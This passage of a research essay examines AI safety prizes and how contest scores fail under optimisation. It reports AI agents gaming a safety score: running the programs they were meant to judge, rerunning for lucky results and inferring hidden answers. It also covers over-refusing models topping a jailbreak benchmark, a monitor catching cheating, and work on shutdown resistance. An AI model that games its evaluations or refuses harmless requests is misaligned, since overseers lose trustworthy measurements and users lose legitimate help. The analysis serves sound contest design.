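| Gray Swan, arena | $300,000 | Successful attacks on AI systems | Scored |
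| Center for AI Safety, SafeBench | $250,000 | New safety benchmarks | Juried |
| Alignment Research Center, random-network contest | At least $100,000 | Estimates of a network's average output | Scored, with a juried prize for ideas |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, retroactive prizes | $75,000 by September 2026 | Finished work on corrigibility | Juried, by one person |
| Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel, hidden-trigger contest | $50,000 | Finding the trigger in a tampered model | Checked against a known answer |
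| Cambridge Digital Minds, Inter-AI Morality Prize | $20,000 first prize | Ideas and experiments on how AI systems treat one another | Juried |
| AIMO Interpretability Challenge | — | Interpretability research | — |
| Stanford, predictive evaluation contest | — | Predictive evaluation of AI systems | — |

The seven prizes with a known sum total about $1.8 million. The two most clearly open to conceptual work, on corrigibility and on morality between AI systems, account for $95,000, or about 5 percent. Without Martian's prize their share would be 12 percent, so the figure depends heavily on one sponsor. The sums are also not strictly comparable, since one is a first prize and another is a running total.

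Sponsors seem quite willing to use judges. Of the six prizes with a known judging method, three are entirely juried and a fourth is partly juried. But most of the money is for studying, attacking or testing AI systems that people can already run. This supports a milder version of the claim that sponsors choose problems they can score, namely that they choose problems that allow experiments and then often let people decide who did best. Companies have practical reasons to care about flaws in current systems, so their choices don't prove they were looking for something easy to measure.

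The prizes are small compared with the demand for ordinary funding. Applicants to Harms's fund, which covers only corrigibility, asked for more in a single round than all the known purses in the table combined. Prize money on this scale could hardly have paid for much of the field's research time. If prizes do have much influence, it probably comes through reputation and through signals about which problems matter, as the studies of medals and honours suggest.

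No published study appears to have measured whether prizes redirect effort within AI safety. Wentworth describes imaginary researchers who drift toward easier problems, and Rethink Priorities offered a judgement about prizes diverting effort, without data. None of the studies from other fields included a research problem like corrigibility.

Sponsors could cheaply collect some of the missing evidence. Before announcing the winners, they could ask entrants what they had worked on in the previous year and what they would have done with the time they spent on the contest. A year later, they could compare what the entrants had published with the work of similar researchers who had not entered. One contest would probably be too small. Brunt and colleagues had 454 repeat entrants and still could not rule out a moderate amount of switching, and SafeBench drew far fewer entries. Several sponsors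 would have to ask the same questions and pool the answers. Even then, they would miss students who never enter but choose a thesis topic partly because they read about a prize.

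## Does a contest score still track safety once entrants optimise it?

Whether entrants raise a score without making anything safer is easier to study than diversion, because anyone can try a winning method on a new test.

### Four ways a score can fail

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, building on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

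The simplest is regressional Goodhart. Any imperfect score mixes quality with error, so a sponsor who picks the highest score is partly picking the luckiest error. Write an entry's score as

M = G + N,

where G is its true quality and N is noise. Suppose the two are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 4.6. Quality and noise vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, and the winner's expected true quality is only about 2.3.

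| Entries | Average winning score | Winner's expected true quality | Expected quality of the truly best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Here the top scorer is still the sponsor's best choice, and a larger field still produces a better winner, but the winning score overstates the winner's quality. In a second test with fresh noise, the winner of the 1,000-entry contest would score about 2.3 on average.

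This fairly mild result depends on the noise being well behaved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising a score depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors are rare but huge, further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Suppose five of the 1,000 entries exploit a bug in the scoring program that is worth 10 extra points. One of those five will almost certainly win, and its expected true quality is about 0.8, lower than that of the winner of a ten-entry contest in which no one exploits the bug.

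Extremal Goodhart occurs when entrants push a score beyond the range where it used to track quality. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant points out that the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In a jailbreak contest, models that refuse more of the attack prompts are usually safer, but this pattern fails when an entrant submits a model that also refuses harmless requests, such as for recipes.

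In causal Goodhart, an entrant changes something that merely accompanies quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may come to score longer answers higher. A team that trains its model to write more, even in good faith, will then gain marks without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goal differs from the sponsor's, and a prize creates such people because entrants can want the money whether or not the sponsor gets a safer model. Manheim and Garrabrant name this version after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The contest equivalent is an entrant who works out the hidden answers and submits them. An adversary can also exploit the other three weaknesses. *Embedded Agency*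 (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to correct, since a sponsor who knows how noisy the score is can adjust for it. Garrabrant says researchers understand very little about how to prevent the adversarial form, beyond hiding the measure from people who might game it.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents spent five days trying to raise a single safety score. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgement. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

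Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. On the main task, the models had to say which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The student could learn from the teacher's error-prone labels but never saw the correct ones. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

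where the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 65 percent, the score is 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and posting their findings to a shared forum. They reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

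The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112. The researchers were also tuning old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. And the agents could submit as often as they liked and see their score each time, so they reached 0.97 on a test they had spent days optimising against.

The agents also found ways to score without solving the problem. On a maths version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or sorted them by which model had probably written them. Some agents trained from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, deliberately exploiting regressional Goodhart. Others inferred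 some of the hidden answers from small changes in their own scores. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove exploitable patterns from the data but did not predict these tricks.

When the nine agents, all optimising for the same target, chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They still reached almost three times the human score, but they did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data.

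To see whether the gains were real, the researchers tested the two best methods on maths and coding data that the agents had not worked on. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice what the best human-tuned method recovered on code. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer on code.

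Wen and colleagues then tried the method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap between the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they read the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one method, so the trial is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale. But a sponsor who had paid for the 0.78 result would not yet have had a measurable improvement in a real product.

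### Ten failures with several tests each

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a score that was harder to game. Teams of five agents worked on ten problems, one at a time. These included deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data). The teams tried each method by training a small open model for about 30 minutes, and could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

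Every problem had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of 20 percent. A method that closes half the gap on all three gets 50 percent either way, so it ranks lower under an ordinary average but higher under the geometric mean. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

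The rules also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. Agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that each problem also had a hidden benchmark.

The gains carried over to the hidden benchmark, where the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They made the models safer in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and questions the model over several turns. This is the strongest evidence here that heavily optimising a safety score can improve safety itself.

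Chen and colleagues also tried optimising one benchmark at a time, and the benefit largely disappeared. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the benchmark the agents were optimising, but 2.0 percent on a second benchmark and −11.9 percent on a third, where it left the model worse than before. Three more teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods between them. All three raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods' average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

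Those jailbreak runs also produced a clear case of extremal Goodhart. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for the other methods. In the worst case, the model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests. A contest scored on HarmBench alone would have awarded the prize to one of these over-refusing models.

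Even a combined score may stop being informative near the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues took four methods from different points on the leaderboard and audited them for deception and prompt injection. They used Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer.

| Position among ranked methods | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
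| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and climbing from there to the top added little or none. Regressional Goodhart would produce this pattern if luck accounted for most of the differences among good methods. But four methods per problem are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed. The bottom row for deception also matters to sponsors, because a method with a slightly positive score made the model significantly more deceptive than no training did.

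The human comparison in this study deserves less weight than the tests of generalisation. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and revision might have fixed some of the failed ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per problem. Even if all the ideas were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

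Anthropic says in its short account of the study that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent. The human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, whereas the agents' figure comes from their best methods. The best human proposal did far better than average, and the agents' best method beat that proposal by 20 percent.

In a part of the study closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems at once in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for a method that used about 2,400 training examples. But Petri was the target this time and so was no longer an independent check, which makes the 65 percent weaker evidence of a general improvement than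 the results on the smaller models.

### What carries over to contests between people

Neither study was a contest between people. The agents had no other research to abandon, so the results can't show whether a prize diverts anyone. The agents also pooled their code and findings, which people competing for a large prize would often hide. They had no reputation to lose, so people might cheat less than they did for fear of exposure, though a $100,000 prize might make people cheat more.

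The findings about tests apply to human contests better than the findings about contestants do. If the most common answer is usually right, any entrant who looks for that pattern can exploit it. The distinction between human and AI entrants is also already fading. At the April price of $22 an hour, a team with $10,000 could buy about 450 hours of an agent's time. A scored safety contest in late 2026 is therefore likely to be partly a contest between agents, and the Alignment Research Center seems to expect this of its own contest.

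Anthropic chose the April problem because it had a single objective measure, and the August study also left out tasks that are hard to supervise. Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-specified problems and free people to work on vaguer, riskier ones. If that happens, scored prizes might divert fewer researchers than they once did, because fewer people would be needed to win them, but the sponsors' money would still go to problems with a score.

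The largest set of records from contests between people comes from Kaggle, and it is reassuring. Kaggle splits its test data at random into a public part, which determines the rankings while a contest runs, and a private part, which determines the winner. If entrants were merely fitting the public part, their scores should fall on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) checked 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

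They found much less overfitting than theory had led people to fear. In the contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores nearly always rose together, even in one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of entries, the gap between the two scores was typically under 1 percentage point. The few large gaps mostly came from flawed tests. One contest had a public test of only 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Nearly all the contests with large gaps were classroom contests, which may have had less quality control than the ones with prize money. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also describes these results as surprising, and adds that models kept nearly the same ranking when researchers tested them on new images for ImageNet, a heavily reused benchmark.

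This record addresses only part of the worry about safety prizes. Kaggle draws its public and private test sets from the same pool, so the private score can reveal lucky guesses and excessive tuning, but not a shortcut that works throughout the pool. An agent that always picked the most common maths answer would score just as well on a private half. Kaggle sponsors also often want exactly what they score, such as a correct forecast of what a customer will buy. A safety sponsor who scores refusals is using them as a proxy for safety, and a random split of the test can't measure how far the two differ.

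The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, is an example from safety research itself. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they get bigger, since such tasks might reveal that ordinary training was teaching bad behaviour. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. Entrants wrote a set of test questions and showed the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then checked for the same trend on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting quirks of the GPT-3 models.

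The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize received 99 submissions. They gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000 and awarded no first or second prizes. One winning task asked a model to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", and larger models were more likely to write "fonder". *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers' announcement of the second-round winners, says that robust examples were rare and idiosyncratic, and that many seemed too niche to reveal an important risk.

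Many of the winning trends then reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. A possible explanation is that medium-sized models can do only part of a task. Asked what a beagle is *not*, small models guess, medium-sized ones identify it as a dog but miss the "not", and large enough ones account for it. None of the contest's private models was large enough to show the reversal.

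The prize was still useful despite the reversals. As Wei and colleagues stress, PaLM still did poorly on several of the tasks, and its largest version was sometimes no better than its smallest. The prompt injection trend reversed in the opposite direction, with models improving at first and then becoming more vulnerable as they grew. McKenzie and colleagues expected that weakness to last, and sponsors were still paying for tests of it in 2025. The prize also gave later researchers a question to pursue. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), for example, looks for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. But a sponsor who had treated the 11 trends as forecasts would have been wrong about most of them within eight months.

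### Safeguards that the evidence supports

The best-supported safeguard is a hidden test that differs in kind from the public one. A random split, as on Kaggle, helps to rule out lucky scores but isn't enough to catch shortcuts, and even a modest change of data may not be enough. In the April experiment, tricks that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also worked on the harder or newer questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside. In the August study, most of the hidden benchmarks came from different sources than the public ones. The hidden test for prompt injection involved an agent using tools, which none of the public tests did.

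A sponsor can go further and write the test after entries close. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a coding contest that did this with 616 teams. Nobody can leak questions that don't exist yet or tune an entry to them. Entrants had to wait three months for the results, though, and the approach suits subjects such as software, where new material keeps appearing.

There is also good evidence for scoring several benchmarks together. In the model with equal noise and quality, averaging four tests with independent errors raises the winner's expected true quality from 2.3 to 2.9. The August experiments compared one benchmark with several but didn't compare different kinds of average, so the case for a geometric mean rests more on arithmetic than on experimental results. A geometric mean does stop an entrant from sacrificing one benchmark to win on the rest. It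 can't help if all the benchmarks share a flaw, such as rewarding a model for refusing everything, so the sponsor must also check for side effects.

Such checks need far more questions than sponsors may expect. In the August study, each capability test had 200 or 300 questions, and the check was certain to detect only losses larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell on all ten problems, by around 10 points on half of them, yet every winning method passed. The safety benchmarks were just as small, averaging about 200 examples, so chance alone could typically move a score near 50 percent by 3.5 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting.

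Limiting the number of submissions has weaker support. Wen and colleagues found that a limit stopped the agents' tricks only when it allowed around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their attempts. Revealing less with each score may help more. The agents recovered hidden answers partly because every question had only two options, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites earlier work showing that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit in this way.

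Somebody also has to read the entries. Anthropic caught and disqualified the April shortcuts by examining what the agents had done. In August, an AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. Two-thirds of those had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor was the same model as the agents, and its task was easier because they tended to state their intentions in their written reasoning. Human entrants are unlikely to disclose theirs, so sponsors should require code that others can run.

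The top scores on the August leaderboard are close together, which is a reason not to pay much more for first place than for tenth, at least until the sponsor has retested the leading entries. This recommendation is based on evidence from only eight methods, and it conflicts with the advice from Qiu and colleagues to make prizes steep. Steep prizes could still work if a large new test, rather than the leaderboard, determined the final ranking.

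The Inverse Scaling Prize supports two further precautions. Its organisers reserved the right to withhold the top prizes and used it when entries fell short, leaving about $195,000 unspent. The reversals on PaLM also suggest holding back part of the prize money until someone can test the winning entries on the next generation of models. One commenter on the organisers' announcement proposed keeping half of the winning tasks secret until then, so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

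## Can judges recognise conceptual progress?

When no one can write a hidden test, as with a problem like defining corrigibility, the sponsor has to ask people which entries are good. If those people can't tell, a juried prize replaces a bias toward measurable work with a bias toward whatever the jury likes. Four contests between 2017 and 2023 paid for conceptual work on AI risk and left enough of a record to check whether their judges could tell.

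| Contest | Question | Entries | Money awarded | Basis for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Any new idea about aligning future AI | About 100 in four rounds | $60,000 | Subjective judgement |
| Latent-knowledge prize, 2022 | How to train an AI system to report what it knows | 197 | $274,000 | Whether the judges needed a new counterexample |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | How to prevent unintended goals and resistance to shutdown | 118 | About $66,000 | Understanding, explanation and candour about limitations |
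| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | When transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be | 135 | $225,000 | Whether an entry informed the judges' beliefs |

### Four rounds of subjective judging

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize with $5,000 from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had the final say in the judging. Entrants had two months to publish novel ideas, of any length, about aligning AI systems smarter than people. Research on the dangers of existing systems did not qualify, so the rules favoured the long-horizon work that scored prizes leave out.

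| Round | Entries | Paid | Top award |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant, for a taxonomy of Goodhart's law |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, for a paper on sources of misalignment |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy, for a research agenda based on learning theory |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | Alexander Turner, for a way to penalise side effects; Abram Demski and Garrabrant, for *Embedded Agency* |

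(LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

The first winner has lasted well, and British government researchers were still citing the paper based on it in 2026. The prize also seems to have caused the work. In the comments on *Announcement*, where Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) published the results, Garrabrant said that the post had sat about 20 percent finished in a drafts folder for months and probably would have stayed there without the prize. Kosoy later said much the same about the winning agenda. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem, so the juried prize was a reason to write something less formal.

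We can't infer from successes like these how good the judges were, because nobody seems to have followed the losing entries. Between them, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared eight of the 17 awards. They may have done the best work, but the entries were public and mostly signed, so the judges usually knew whose work they were reading.

A popular vote would not obviously have done better. Readers' votes ranked Garrabrant's four candidate posts for the second round in exactly the opposite order to Garrabrant's own ranking of their importance, though authors can misjudge their own work. The organisers accepted all four as one entry.

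Readers also disagreed about what the money was for. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second-round *Announcement* (2018), one reader saw little point in rewarding Everitt and Hutter's paper, which was 67 pages long and already under way. Christiano replied that a rule against such awards would push every winner to claim that the prize had changed their plans, and would save money only by taking it from people doing good alignment work.

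When entries fell to 12, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave entrants more than twice as long for the next round, but received 10. They then ended the prize. In the comments on the final *Announcement* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019), Slepnev reported having suggested the cancellation because the prize offered little money or prestige, its main demand was on the organisers' time, and running a project that wasn't growing was no fun. Several readers said they had stopped entering, or never started, because the winning work looked too polished or would have been done anyway. Slepnev concluded that the money might be better spent on bringing in beginners, who need small, steady rewards more than a competition.

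One commenter thought the organisers had given up too soon. The commenter argued that if a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, they will retrain only once they believe the prizes will continue, and that could easily take more than a year. Expecting newcomers to produce the field's best work within six months means assuming that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can do it. The commenter wanted sponsors to commit to several rounds in advance.

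The AI Alignment Prize can't settle this, since it ran for just over a year and its organisers announced each round only after the last one ended, so nobody could have planned a two-year project around it. The number of entries fell, but as far as anyone can tell from the winners, their quality didn't, and *Embedded Agency* came from the smallest round.

### Answering an idea with a counterexample

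The Alignment Research Center found a more disciplined way to judge ideas. Its 2022 contest was on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice abandoned in Wentworth's story. In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, learns to predict what the camera will show next. It may come to represent facts that the camera doesn't show, for instance that a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions.

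People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, and two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A "direct translator" reports the predictor's own information about what happened, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when an honest answer matters. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the training does not favour either reporter.

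Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the direct translator, but they didn't have to solve the whole problem to win a prize. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on a published list, so that the judges needed a new one to break it. A sufficiently promising proposal, or one that took a new idea to break, could earn $50,000. The judges also offered money for new counterexamples, for clarifying the problem, and for promising ideas they had already considered.

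One group of entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what really happened. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

Suppose 100 internal states all produce the same video of an untouched diamond, but in five of them a thief has taken it. The human simulator answers "safe" every time. The direct translator answers "safe" 95 times and "stolen" five times, so it earns a reward for varying its answers. A reporter that treats the internal state as a random number and answers "stolen" in five arbitrary states earns the same reward. Those five answers will identify an average of 0.25 real thefts, which is no better than guessing. If this reporter is simpler than the direct translator, training may well produce it instead.

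That counterexample was already on the list, so the best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions of $1,000. Other entrants wanted the answers to be useful as well as varied. They proposed training a second AI system to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, a task for which random answers are not much use, and rewarding the reporter when the second system did well.

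The reporter could still cheat by hiding a code in its phrasing, and the judges thought this loophole was so obvious that proposals which left it open deserved no more than an honourable mention. So some entrants removed the phrasing, for example by allowing only a few possible answers, and required the answers to be consistent with one another. The judges then had to imagine a reporter that hides its code in made-up facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial new assumption about the world, so they awarded these proposals full prizes.

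The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, but nobody won $50,000. The organisers were surprised by the quality of the entries and by how similar they were, since most explored approaches the organisers had already considered.

The main advantage of this method is that entrants learn why their ideas fail, and outsiders can check the reasons. It still required judgement, and the organisers acknowledged making many fuzzy calls, applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and probably making plenty of mistakes, which they had no time to correct. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first batch of 30 proposals produced eight winners. If each received one prize, about 27 percent of the early proposals won, compared with about 14 percent of the later ones. Later entrants may have written weaker proposals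 or faced a longer list of counterexamples, so the difference may not reflect the judges' standards.

Some entrants disputed the verdicts. One posted two rejected outlines and asked the organisers why they didn't qualify. Another, who had received an honourable mention, argued that the judges' counterexample did not apply. Christiano replied that he had misremembered the proposal, and after a long exchange realised that he had been looking at a different submission from the same person. He then agreed that the idea looked more promising than some similar ones, and suggested a counterexample that he hadn't fully worked out. The exchange casts doubt on the original verdict but supports judging by counterexample, because the two of them could argue about a specific claim until they found the misunderstanding.

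If a proposal survives, the judges have only failed to think of a counterexample so far. The method also requires agreement about what counts as failure. Everyone agrees that a system has failed if it knows the diamond is gone but reports that the diamond is safe, but there is no agreement about what a corrigible system should do when the person it answers to dies, so describing that case would not refute a proposal. Another commenter objected that requiring a method to work in every imaginable case ruled out the most promising approaches.

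### Essays on unintended goals and shutdown

The AI Alignment Awards came closer to the hard cases. The organisers posed two problems in late 2022. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a robot that has always found its reward behind a red door might learn to seek red doors instead of the reward. The shutdown problem is how to ensure that a powerful system will let people turn it off. Entrants submitted a summary of up to 500 words and could attach longer work.

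In the comments on the AI Alignment Awards announcement, a reader quoted an early version of the rules. It gave 25 percent of the marks for understanding the problem, 50 percent for explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced the science, and 25 percent for explaining the proposal's limitations. An entry needed 85 marks to reach the senior judges, so one with full marks for understanding and limitations needed 35 of the 50 marks for the proposal. These are sensible criteria for finding talented people, which was one of the organisers' aims, but they reward clear explanation at least as much as being right.

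The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work, but the results list seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that an $11,000 winner's proposal "isn't particularly promising" but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Another entry won $5,000 for suggesting that researchers represent how some human values serve others, an idea that Wentworth described as new to him. But judges can recognise novelty only relative to what they have read, and a reader then pointed to two earlier papers on something similar by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham.

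The two largest shutdown prizes went to work that included proofs. Elliott Thornley won $16,000 for two theorems on why useful agents tend to interfere with their off-switch, and a proposal to train agents that have no preference about when shutdown happens. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for using an example with four actions to prove that two reasonable-sounding conditions conflict. The first is that between two actions with the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. The second is that if one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, even if the two carry different chances of shutdown. An agent that follows the second condition won't sacrifice any of its score to change the chance of shutdown.

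| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| B | 10% | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| C | 90% | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| D | 90% | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |

The first condition implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D. The second implies that it prefers B to C, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1, and D to A, because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. So its preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

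Anyone can check that arithmetic in a minute. It is much harder to judge whether these conditions are the right ones to care about, though Nate Soares, who commented on both entries for the panel, expected the result to be useful for analysing other proposals. A third shutdown prize went to an empirical paper that used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Even a jury looking for conceptual work may be drawn to the parts it can verify. But any such preference was far weaker than in a scored contest, since the other four winning entries were mostly frameworks and proposals without finished proofs or experiments.

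The strongest objections concerned how the contest would look to outsiders. One machine-learning researcher counted only one first-author paper at a leading conference among the four judges, and guessed that more than 60 percent of colleagues who looked at the panel would react badly. Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, thought the judging would probably be fair, but that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He said the Inverse Scaling Prize had reduced these problems with a more precise rubric and a larger, more diverse panel.

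The organisers replied that they would also prefer precise criteria, but nobody had yet defined these problems well enough to write any. They had chosen as judges some of the few people who had thought about the problems in depth. That is a fair defence of the panel's expertise, but it also explains why the panel was so insular. If only a handful of people understand a problem, any expert jury will consist of people who know each other's views.

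Another commenter, who had worked on corrigibility for years, associated two of the judges with the belief that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. The commenter considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved and listed papers with mathematical proofs, whereas Hudson saw little progress. When experts disagree this much about whether a question is still open, the choice of judges could easily decide who wins.

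### A prize for informing the judges

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, ran its AI Worldviews Contest to find arguments that might change its views on AI. It had published its judges' starting estimates, which ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, and from about 5 to 50 percent for the chance of an existential catastrophe if such a system arrived by 2070.

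According to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked for considerations that changed or clarified their beliefs, an unusually concrete criterion for a contest about ideas. A sponsor could almost turn this into a score by asking each judge for a probability estimate before and after reading an essay. But a persuasive essay can shift an estimate even if it is wrong. The shift also depends on the judge's starting view, since an argument that moves one judge from 45 percent to 10 may not move another who was already at 10.

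Six entries won between $25,000 and $50,000 each. Jason Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement gave no before-and-after estimates. Readers asked whether any winning entry had changed a judge's mind, which seems a reasonable question given the contest's purpose.

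The winners were mostly more sceptical of AI risk than the sponsor, Open Philanthropy. But it had asked for challenges to its views, so entrants could have disagreed with it and still been writing to please the judges. The other contests gave entrants feedback, which improves the work but also teaches them what the judges like. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize commented on early drafts, and the Alignment Research Center offered to tell entrants whether an outline was likely to qualify.

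Recognising conceptual progress also takes expert time. If three judges each spent an hour on every one of the Worldviews Contest's 135 entries, that would take 405 hours, or about ten working weeks. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards planned to save time by having students and junior researchers screen the entries if many arrived. Under that plan, the least experienced judges would decide whether an odd idea reached an expert.

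### How experts misjudge new ideas

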